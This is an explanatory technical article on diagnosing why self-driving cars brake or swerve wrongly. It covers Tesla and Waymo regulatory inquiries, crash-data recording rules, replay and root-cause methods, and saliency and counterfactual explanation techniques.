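# Why a self-driving car braked or swerved: counterfactual and saliency analysis of perception failures

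## What has to be explained when a self-driving car brakes or swerves

Saliency analysis and counterfactual analysis are methods for finding out why a self-driving car acted as it did. Engineers use them when a car brakes on an empty road, swerves for no visible reason or hits something it should have avoided, and they cannot tell why from the recording alone. Saliency analysis marks the regions of a camera image that contributed to the software's output. Counterfactual analysis changes something in the image or the scene and checks whether the output changes too. Both come from general research on machine learning, and researchers have applied them to driving since the late 2010s. What they can explain depends on how the car's software works and on what went wrong.

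### From sensors to brakes

The older design is a chain of separate programs. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw data. A perception program turns the data into a description of the scene that includes cars, people, lanes and signs, with their positions and speeds. A prediction program estimates where moving objects will go next. A planner chooses the car's path and speed, and control software converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. STANLEY, which in 2005 became the first driverless car to complete the 142-mile desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, worked this way. So did BOSS, which won DARPA's city race two years later (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*).

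In such a chain, "the cause" can mean the module where the error occurred. Suppose the log shows that perception reported a stationary car 40 metres ahead where the road was clear, and that the planner braked for it. The planner responded correctly to its input, so the fault lies earlier in the chain. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count this traceability as the advantage of the modular design. Its drawback is that errors pass from one module to the next and accumulate. A small distance error in perception may do no harm until the planner applies a cautious rule to it, and the braking then has a cause in both modules.

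An end-to-end model is one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path or control command. Engineers usually train it to imitate recorded human driving, or let it learn by trial and error. The network need not have any internal representation of the fact that there is a car ahead, although some designs keep distinct perception and planning stages and train them together. Zablocki and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether an explanation method applied to such a network explains the perception, the reasoning or the decision. An investigator who cannot trace an error to a separate stage has to look for a feature of the input without which the output would have been different.

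The newest family adds language. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) reads camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, sum up the design in one line:

a = H(F(x | θ))

Here the input x consists of images, sometimes lidar, the car's own speed and steering angle, and often an instruction such as "turn left". F is a large vision-language model with learned parameters θ, and H is the part that turns F's internal representation into an action a. Some VLAs do this in a single system. In others, the language model only passes guidance to a separate planner, which again raises the older question of which part was at fault.

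The model's output a may be a list of future positions, a speed and curvature over time, direct steering and brake values, or words. A model that outputs positions has no "brake" output, so an analyst has to decide what in the path counts as braking before explaining it.

A VLA can give reasons for its driving in words, but those words are another output of the network. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) faults end-to-end models without language for offering no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Alpamayo-R1, one of the recent VLAs listed in *ExploreVLA* (2026), is designed to tie a written chain of causes to the predicted path. Even so, the words "slowing for the pedestrian" can accompany a path that the network would have produced with no pedestrian there, so an investigator also has to check whether the words influenced the path.

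### Invented, missed and mishandled hazards

Phantom braking is braking when no hazard justifies it. On 16 February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The driver remains responsible in these cars, which have driver-assistance systems. In its opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), NHTSA reported 354 complaints and about 416,000 cars. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June 2026, lists 314 complaints as of the opening day and 695,000 cars. By the closing date, NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 through Tesla, for a total of 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates.

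The typical complaint describes a car at highway speed slowing by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The closure became public on 2 July, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency based it on the low hazard to drivers and the drop in incidents.

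NHTSA names no cause in the closing document, but it records some circumstances that may point to one. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the roadway. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras together to cameras alone. In February and March 2022 Tesla released software updates aimed at the unexpected braking.

After more than four years, the idea that shadows made the cars brake is still an untested suspicion, at least in public. Sunny roads with shadows are common, and NHTSA gives no figure for how often the same cars crossed such shadows without braking. The later fall in reports fits a successful repair, but it could also reflect fading publicity, since NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. The agency adds that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect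 exists.

A missed hazard is the reverse case, in which the software does not register something that is there. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes of Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more capable assistance system, in glare, fog and airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can end in a recall. The document that opened this stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents still to be analysed. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars.

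NHTSA describes two perception failures in Tesla's FSD software. In crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not warn of poor camera visibility until immediately before impact. Tesla has since updated the component that detects poor visibility. According to the company's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. AP (2026) put this more strongly, reporting that Tesla told regulators the three crashes would not have happened.

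The inquiry still seems to be open. NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026. It later gave the company until 23 September to finish answering eight of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall or closure had become public by early December.

The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), also contains a definition of the driving task that separates detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events from responding to them appropriately. This distinction identifies a third kind of failure, in which the car detects an object correctly but responds wrongly. It may register a cyclist in good time but pass too close, or correctly place a stationary vehicle beside the road but brake as if that vehicle were in the lane. From outside, this kind of failure is hard to tell from a failure to detect. CNA's *House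 Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* summarises a separate NHTSA inquiry into 2.9 million FSD-equipped Teslas, which followed more than 50 reports of traffic-law violations. According to AP, these include running red lights. A bystander's video of a car running a red light would look the same whether the car had failed to detect the light or had detected it and driven on.

Invented and missed hazards are also connected because reducing one can increase the other. If a car brakes whenever a score passes a threshold, engineers can prevent some phantom braking by raising the threshold, but the car will then ignore some real hazards whose scores fall just below it. In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it observed, including any change in the rate of missed detections.

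### The model's output and the crash

Explaining why a model produced an output is only part of explaining why a crash happened. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, and investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active. If his account is correct, analyzing the network might show why it planned a path through cones and flares, but not why the car's driver monitoring didn't wake him or why he thought he could sleep.

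Sometimes a driving model plays no part in what the car did. In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall some 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration. The agency said the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations address the narrow question. Both apply to a decision model, which is whichever model produced the output (stop, go, or a path) that the analyst wants to explain.

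### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

A saliency map marks how much each region of the image contributed to an output, according to one of many methods that do not always agree. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed slightly and in a meaningful way, for which the decision model decides differently. Zablocki and colleagues describe the contrast as "where" against "what", since the map shows where in the image the influence lay and the counterfactual shows what would have to be different there for the decision to change. If a map highlights a dark band on the road, the reader still does not know whether the darkness, the straight edge or the position in the lane mattered. A counterfactual in which the band is paler and the car drives on shows that the darkness mattered, but it tests only that change and not the edge or the position.

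The general definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have got it with an income of £45,000. In general form, a model gave score p because variables V had the values v₁, v₂, …, and it would have given a different score p′ if V had taken the values v₁′, v₂′, … with every other variable unchanged. The best such explanation changes as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the outcome differs.

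Wachter and colleagues add that such a statement describes what the model "believes", which may be false. They compare this to a person who trusts someone more for being a Capricorn, where the star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. This kind of explanation suits phantom braking well, because the analyst wants to know what the software treated as a hazard on a road that had none.

Counterfactuals are harder to use when the input is a picture. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, as a variable like income does, and a model's decision can flip after changes to many pixels that no person would notice. Zablocki and colleagues therefore require that a counterfactual be a likely input as well as one close to the original. Counterfactuals are also seldom unique. If two objects each add to a car's tendency to brake, removing either may be enough to prevent the braking, and "it braked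 because of this one" is then true of both. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals partly for this reason.

Either kind of explanation can also be convincing but wrong. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, whereas a plausible one only sounds right to the reader. A map that highlights a pedestrian looks sensible to an engineer even if the network was responding to the kerb behind the pedestrian. Zablocki and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on people to judge saliency methods risk selecting the most persuasive method over the most accurate. A passenger who wants reassurance may not notice the difference, but an investigator who accepts a plausible but wrong explanation will repair the wrong thing.

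### The overpass case

An invented example, the overpass case, illustrates each step of the analysis. A car travelling along an open road at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) brakes at 4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds and slows to 20 − 4 × 1.5 = 14 m/s. It loses about 13 mph, which is within the range typical of the Tesla complaints. The car covers 25.5 metres while braking instead of 30, so a vehicle behind that did not react would come 4.5 metres closer.

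A bridge's shadow across the road and a lorry parked on the shoulder stand out in the camera's view. The lane ahead is empty. The decision model outputs a brake score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when the score is above 0.50. The score is now 0.90.

The software may have treated the shadow as an obstacle, which would be an invented hazard. It may have made a different perception error by placing the lorry in the lane, or it may have placed the lorry correctly and responded wrongly by braking. The shadow and the lorry may both have contributed, or the cause may be something that nobody watching the video would notice. A counterfactual explanation would be a slightly different version of this scene in which the score drops by at least 0.40, to 0.50 or lower.

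## Reconstructing the event and finding the component that decided

An investigation starts by establishing when the software issued the command to brake or swerve. A brake command comes before the car slows, because the brakes take time to respond, and the images behind it are earlier still, because the software takes time to process them. The analyst finds the first brake command in the log, and then the camera frames that had reached the software by that time. In the overpass case the car travels at 20 metres per second, so an analyst whose timing is off by half a second will study an image taken 10 metres from the right place, with the shadow and the lorry at different sizes and positions.

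The analyst then states the contrast between what the car did and what it should have done. To explain why the car braked rather than held its speed, the analyst looks for what pushed the brake score above 0.50. The reason it braked at 4 m/s² rather than gently may be quite different, perhaps a setting in the control software. In the overpass case, the contrast is between braking and holding speed, so a change made in a later test counts as a fix only if the car then holds its speed.

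### What the car has to record

A log good enough to re-run the event would hold much more than the law requires. It would include the raw sensor data, the messages between components, the commands to the brakes and steering, the driver's use of the pedals and any data received by radio. It would also include the software version and any state the software kept from earlier frames.

The main US federal rule on crash data covers event data recorders, which carmakers fit voluntarily to almost all cars. The 2006 version requires recorders to store five seconds of data from before a crash, such as speed, braking and throttle position, at two samples a second. At that rate, a recorder would capture three readings of the braking in the overpass case. NHTSA later found that five seconds of data often missed critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and in crashes where a car left the road,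 so in December 2024 it raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. Carmakers objected that this needs more memory and backup power, and NHTSA postponed the change in *Event Data Recorders* (2026). A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

The rule covers only an "event", meaning a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches a trigger threshold, or the firing of an airbag or similar restraint. Phantom braking that ends without a collision, as in the Tesla complaints, normally leaves no such record. Even after a crash, speed and pedal readings can't show what the software detected.

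The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for time-stamped entries when the driving system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for or falls back to a safe state. The storage system must also record continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a triggering event such as a collision. An April proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*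 (2026), required camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, but the drafters amended the data-recording provisions again before the June vote.

Braking without a collision is also a problem for event recording. In March 2026 the UN working group was still discussing whether and how to record near misses. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the industry associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months. A recorder that saved every hard stop would catch phantom braking, but it would also fill up with justified stops. For an event like the overpass case, the investigator therefore depends largely on what the manufacturer chose to log.

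### Replaying the recording

Replay feeds the recorded input to the same version of the software and checks whether the same command comes out. The command can differ because driving software consists of many programs that exchange messages, and a message that arrives slightly late can pair a camera frame with the wrong lidar scan. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by synchronising the simulator with the driving software, sending any substituted message at the same rate as the original, and verifying that they could reproduce the failures.

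In the overpass case, replay reproduces the braking in all 10 runs. The recording therefore contains enough to produce the braking reliably, and the analyst can now change parts of it. Ten runs do not prove that replay will always produce the braking, since a true rate of 74% would still give ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

If the braking had recurred in only 3 runs, that would show that the recorded input can produce it but that something outside the analyst's control also affects the outcome. Possible sources include message timing, a random number inside the planner, or a memory of earlier frames that the log did not capture. The shadow or the lorry could still be a cause, because either could raise the score close to 0.50, where small variations could push it over. The result might also come from a poor replay, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the car behaved on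 the road.

The later tests would then need many more runs. If an analyst erased the shadow and ran the software once, the car would not brake seven times in ten even if the shadow were irrelevant. At a base rate of 30%, nine consecutive runs without braking would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so they would be reasonable evidence that the shadow mattered. But ten replays only narrow the base rate to between 7% and 65%. It would be better to start by replaying the unaltered recording many more times, comparing the scores themselves, and looking for the earliest message at which the braking runs differ from the others. Adaptive interventional debugging (AID), a method built for intermittent failures, combines statistical comparison with interventions. Wang and colleagues point out that it assumes a single root cause.

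### Which component gave the command

Several things can operate a car's brakes, including the planner, a separate emergency braking system and the driver. The command log should record which one braked. In the overpass case, it shows that the learned planner braked and the emergency system did not, so the planner is the decision model to explain. In a cyclist test by the self-driving company Motional, however, a backup system braked. A saliency map of the main model would then explain a decision that did not cause the braking.

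The deciding input can also come from outside the car. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Another car followed, the sixth vehicle to pass the bus. There were no crashes.

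The car had stopped correctly, so the analysis must explain why it then moved off instead of staying stopped. An analysis confined to the camera image might find that the lights and stop arms had influenced the stop, but it could not find the word "No". A bystander's video would not contain that word either, and without a crash an event data recorder need not have kept any data.

The order of events suggests that the reply released the car, but does not establish it. The direct test would be to replay the stop with "Yes" instead of "No" and see whether the car stays stopped, but no result of such a test is public. NTSB still describes its account as preliminary and has published no probable cause, and it has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school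 bus* (2026).

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses shows why the test matters. Its cars had also passed stopped buses in the autumn of 2025, but the company's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves a software fault and no mistaken reply from a remote worker. A release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the event on East Oltorf Street.

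Stopping for a school bus and then driving past it therefore seems to have had at least two causes, and neither need have involved a failure to see the bus. The causes of the other cases remain an open question. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The review will look for the causes of those later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

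### Correcting one component at a time

The command log identifies the component that issued the command, but that component may have responded correctly to bad input. Reading the other components' outputs is not enough to locate the fault, because a component can produce a wrong output simply because its input was wrong. The analyst therefore intervenes by replacing one component's output with a correct one, letting everything after it run as usual, and checking whether the failure disappears.

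Wang and colleagues automated this for perception systems that combine cameras and lidar. Their method, interventional root cause analysis (IRCA), first identifies suspect modules by comparing each module's list of objects with the true scene and checking for four faults: a missing object, a ghost object, a wrong class, or an error in position, speed or size. It then substitutes correct object lists and re-runs the system, starting where branches of the software merge. There it corrects the output of the shortest branch. If the merged result is then correct, the search continues within that branch. If not, the method sets the branch aside and marks the merging module as a suspect, because its output was wrong even with a correct input available. Within a branch, it corrects half of the chain at once, checks whether the failure persists, and keeps halving.

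A module can be at fault even if correcting it alone does not fix the failure. In a recording from Apollo, an open-source driving system, the software missed two pedestrians who were plainly visible to the camera. Correcting the camera detector did not help, because the fusion module still discarded its corrected output. The software registered the pedestrians only when the researchers corrected both modules. Either fault was enough to hide them, so an engineer who tested the modules separately could have wrongly concluded that neither was at fault.

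Parallel branches create the opposite problem. When several branches have missed an object, repairing any one of them may be enough, so "the" root cause is one of several possible repairs. In a road test, the software missed a traffic cone 0.7 metres high and 10 metres ahead. It detected the cone once the lidar detector and the filter that checks its results were both corrected, but Wang and colleagues also found a second causal path to the same failure.

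Most of the testing took place in the CARLA simulator with Autoware, another open-source driving system. The researchers used seven groups of real faults from Autoware's public issue tracker and twelve groups of faults they injected, with 100 scenarios per group. They compared IRCA with three other methods: AID, which is for intermittent failures; DVCA, which searches by halving and stops at the first faulty module it finds; and RCD, which comes from fault-finding in cloud computing. Each method's score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged modules that were at fault and R is the share of faulty modules that the method found.

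| Average F1 (%) | IRCA | AID | DVCA | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 95.4 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 47.2 |
| One injected fault | 96.7 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 87.1 |
| Several injected faults | 88.6 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 59.6 |

IRCA performs about as well as AID on single faults but better when faults overlap, because AID and DVCA then usually identify the right module but miss the others that contributed. IRCA needed about three interventions and less than five minutes to diagnose a real fault.

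The researchers calculated the 95.4% score by giving full credit for finding any one complete causal path. When they required every module on every path, IRCA's score with both camera and lidar fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. The lower score hardly matters for a repair, which needs only one path, but it matters more to an investigator who wants to identify everything that went wrong. The method also leaves out faults that cause a failure only in combination, though Wang and colleagues say they found none among the Autoware reports.

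The evidence on phantom braking is weaker than the headline figure suggests. All seven groups of real faults involved missed objects. Ghost objects, which cause phantom braking, appeared in this comparison only as injected faults, and the score was 77.6% when two modules produced them together.

Two other Autoware cases are more like the overpass case. In one, the car stopped at the foot of a ramp, and in the other it made an emergency stop for a tree beside the road. The researchers ruled out the object-recognition software in both cases and traced the fault to planning. For the ramp, they identified the exact mistake. The planner was receiving unfiltered lidar points as well as perception's finished list of objects, and it treated the rising road as an obstacle. Inspecting only the object list would not have revealed the fault.

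### When nobody has the correct output

Replacing a module's output with the correct one requires knowing the correct output. A simulator supplies the true position of every object, but for a real road event, a person has to reconstruct those positions. If the camera is dirty or damaged, there may be no module to correct. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) instead assume each possible fault in turn, predict what the perception system would output with that fault, and compare each prediction with the actual output.

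The comparison uses a few summary measurements instead of whole images, such as the number of recognisable points in view, the sharpness of the image and the amount of apparent movement. Each candidate fault i has a weight wᵢ, the current degree of belief in it. After a new set of measurements r, the weight becomes

wᵢ′ = wᵢ · p(r | fault i) / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(r | fault j)

Suppose three faults start out equally likely, and the measurements have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under them. The updated probabilities of the faults are then also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second, independent set of measurements with the same probabilities under each fault raises the first fault's probability to 0.78 and lowers the third's to 0.02.

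An active version of the method also chooses the robot's next movement to make the measurements expected from each candidate fault as distinct as possible, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. For example, if a blurred view might come from a damaged lens or from fast rotation, changing the rotation helps tell them apart.

Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft photographing an asteroid. The possible faults were a rapidly moving scene, a damaged camera and a view with too little visible detail. They sampled 30 scenarios for each to learn its typical measurements. When the fault was severe, every method they tried identified it within 0.4 seconds, including simple fixed thresholds. When it was mild, only the active version succeeded in all three cases. The framework assumes that only one fault is present at a time, which is risky for road vehicles, as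 the Apollo pedestrian example shows.

Much of the active version might not carry over to cars. A spacecraft can turn a little to test its camera, but a car in traffic has less freedom to move for a diagnosis. After the event, engineers cannot test any new movements, because the recording contains only those the car made. The passive version could still work on a recording if engineers had measured beforehand how glare, dirt or a failing lens affects that particular camera.

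Both methods also need something to measure or replace between the sensors and the command. In the overpass case, the learned planner goes directly from the camera image to a brake score, without producing a list of objects that an analyst could correct. The analyst can still examine and change the image.

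## Mapping which image regions influenced the decision

In the overpass case, the analyst has a camera image that reliably makes the learned planner brake, and can now map which regions contributed to the score of 0.90. Atakishiyev and colleagues sort the saliency techniques used on driving models by how they work. Some send a signal backwards through the network, some fit a simpler model around the image, some alter the image and record the effect, and others display the network's own attention weights. These techniques measure different things, so two maps of the same decision can differ without either being wrong.

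### Reducing the output to one number

Gradient and perturbation methods can only explain a single number, which some steering networks already produce. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) studies PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA trained to copy human steering. PilotNet outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so driving straight corresponds to zero. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) uses the same output because the steering angle needed for a given bend also depends on the car's geometry.

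For a planned path, the usual solution is to measure how far it moves when the image changes. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance ‖ŷ′ − ŷ‖₂, where ŷ is the path planned from the original image and ŷ′ the path planned from the altered one. If a path has two points and the alteration moves them by 3 and 4 metres, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. Some driving VLAs produce a slightly different path on every run. For these, *What Do They See?* (2026) averages several sampled paths before and after the change, then compares the two mean paths by their average deviation and their deviation at the last point.

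Mapping which image regions influenced a perception program requires a measure suited to its output. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses the similarity between the detection being explained and the detector's output when part of the image is covered.

Distance between paths ignores direction, which is a drawback when analysing phantom braking. A region that shortened the path by 3 metres counts the same as one that lengthened it by that much. Plain gradients cannot use this distance because it is at its minimum of zero for the original image, where its slope carries no information. The planned speed two seconds ahead would be a better measure for a braking event. In the overpass case, the brake score itself works.

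### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output F changes when pixel i changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel, and the simplest saliency map displays its absolute value.

An output can depend heavily on a region and still not respond to small changes there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A brake score can level off in the same way. If a band on the road is much darker than it needs to be to cause braking, making it slightly paler does not change the score.

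Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, which represents the absence of evidence, to the real image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image.

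The attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and advise checking that its score is close to zero. But a planner may well brake when its cameras go dark. If an all-black image scored 0.70 in the overpass case, the attributions would add up to only 0.20 and would explain the difference between two scores that both lead to braking. A black baseline also understates the influence of dark objects. The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is close to zero for a nearly black pixel, so the pixel gets little credit even if the planner reacts strongly to it, and a bridge's shadow may consist largely of such pixels. An image of an evenly sunlit road would be a more useful baseline for this event.

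The Foundation Model Team at the carmaker XPeng (2026) applied the method to a full planner in *TuringPAI*. It compared two versions of a driving VLA that uses seven cameras and plans 72 positions over six seconds. In a daytime left turn, the maps of both versions marked the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a night scene, they marked the traffic signal and the rear of the vehicle in front, with weaker values in the dark surroundings. If the baseline was black, the dark areas would get weak values whatever the planner relied on. The team does not specify how it turned the planned path into one number, and it compared the maps by eye. The maps plausibly show what the planner used, but no test yet supports them.

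### Activations and attention weights

PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns and record where they occur in grids called feature maps. Three further layers turn these into the steering value. Bojarski and colleagues made their saliency maps from the feature maps alone:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one grid.
2. Enlarge the topmost grid to the size of the one below it, and multiply the two cell by cell.
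3. Repeat this layer by layer down to the image, and scale the result to run from 0 to 1.

A region stands out only if it produced strong activity at every level. The maps marked lane lines and the bases of cars, and on roads without lane lines they marked parked cars or the grass at the edge.

This calculation leaves out the three layers that compute the steering. The map would be the same whether those layers turned the features into a left turn or a right turn, so it shows which parts of the image activated the network, but not whether they affected the steering. NVIDIA's team therefore tested the maps by moving parts of the image. They selected all pixels above a threshold in the map, widened these areas by 30 pixels, and called them the salient objects. They then shifted the salient objects, the background or the whole image sideways, and measured the median change in the steering output,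 1/r, over 200 images. Shifting the salient objects changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

That is good evidence that the marked areas contained most of what PilotNet used to steer. It is less precise than the maps suggest, because the widened areas included some of the surroundings, and a median over 200 images does not show that the result holds for any particular one. The test also suits steering better than braking. Moving a lane line sideways changes how the car should steer, but a shadow across the whole road still covers it after a sideways shift.

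Attention weights come from networks that weight some parts of the image more than others. In the network that Kim and Canny built, an image of 80 by 160 pixels becomes a grid of 10 by 20 locations. Each location i receives a score eᵢ, based on its features and on the network's memory of earlier frames, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The network multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight and computes the steering from the result. Features with a weight near zero can hardly affect the output, but a high weight does not guarantee influence. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to give them weight before its later layers can determine that they are irrelevant.

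To find which of these candidates influenced the steering, they scattered 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention was high, and grouped them into clusters, or "blobs". They blacked out each blob in turn, ran the network again and kept only those whose removal appreciably changed the steering. This discarded 62% of the high-attention blobs in one set of recordings (about seven hours of highway and city driving) and 58% in another (about an hour of highway driving).

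An investigator would need to change the procedure in two ways. The first change is to measure how much covering a blob alters the network's output. Kim and Canny describe the effect as a loss of prediction accuracy, meaning agreement with the human driver. When the network has made a mistake, covering the cause should bring its output closer to what a human would do, so this criterion could discard the region that caused the mistake. The second change is to cover blobs together as well as one at a time. If the left and right lane lines are each enough to keep the car centred, covering either one alone has little effect, so the filter removes both. Correcting one module at a time has the same weakness.

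### Hiding parts of the image

Blacking out a blob is already a perturbation method. The simplest kind hides a region R and takes the fall in the output, F(x) − F(x without R), as the region's importance. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, at random. The importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) × Σᵢ F(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

N is the number of random masks, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the image seen through mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and E[M] is the average share of the image left visible. The formula gives the average output over the masked images in which the pixel was visible. With four masks that each leave half the image visible, a pixel visible in two of them, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, gets (0.8 + 0.6) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.7. A pixel with no influence gets the average score over all the masks rather than zero, so an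 analyst has to subtract that average before reading the map as shares of influence.

Petsiuk and colleagues draw their masks on a coarse grid and enlarge them smoothly, because switching single pixels on and off can change a network's output sharply for no meaningful reason. The method needs only the input and the output, so it works on software that investigators can run but whose internals they can't inspect. It requires one run of the planner per mask.

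Dimming a region to black is a poor way to hide a shadow because it makes the dark band darker, and each mask adds new dark patches to the road. The score might stay at 0.90 after masking because the black patch has the same effect as the shadow.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A saliency map needs a check that does not depend on whether it looks sensible to people. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records the model's output after each step. If the map is right, the output falls early. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so the output should rise early. Each test is scored by the area under its output curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. For example, if the outputs in a deletion test are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and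 0.1, the average is 0.35. A second map that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 averages 0.60, so it has ranked the regions less well.

Both tests have the weakness that hiding regions creates images unlike any the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything similar. A score can also rise for that reason, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval patch of pixels on a plain background for a balloon, whatever the patch contains. To reduce the problem, they start the insertion test from a blurred image. In the deletion test they still cover regions with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

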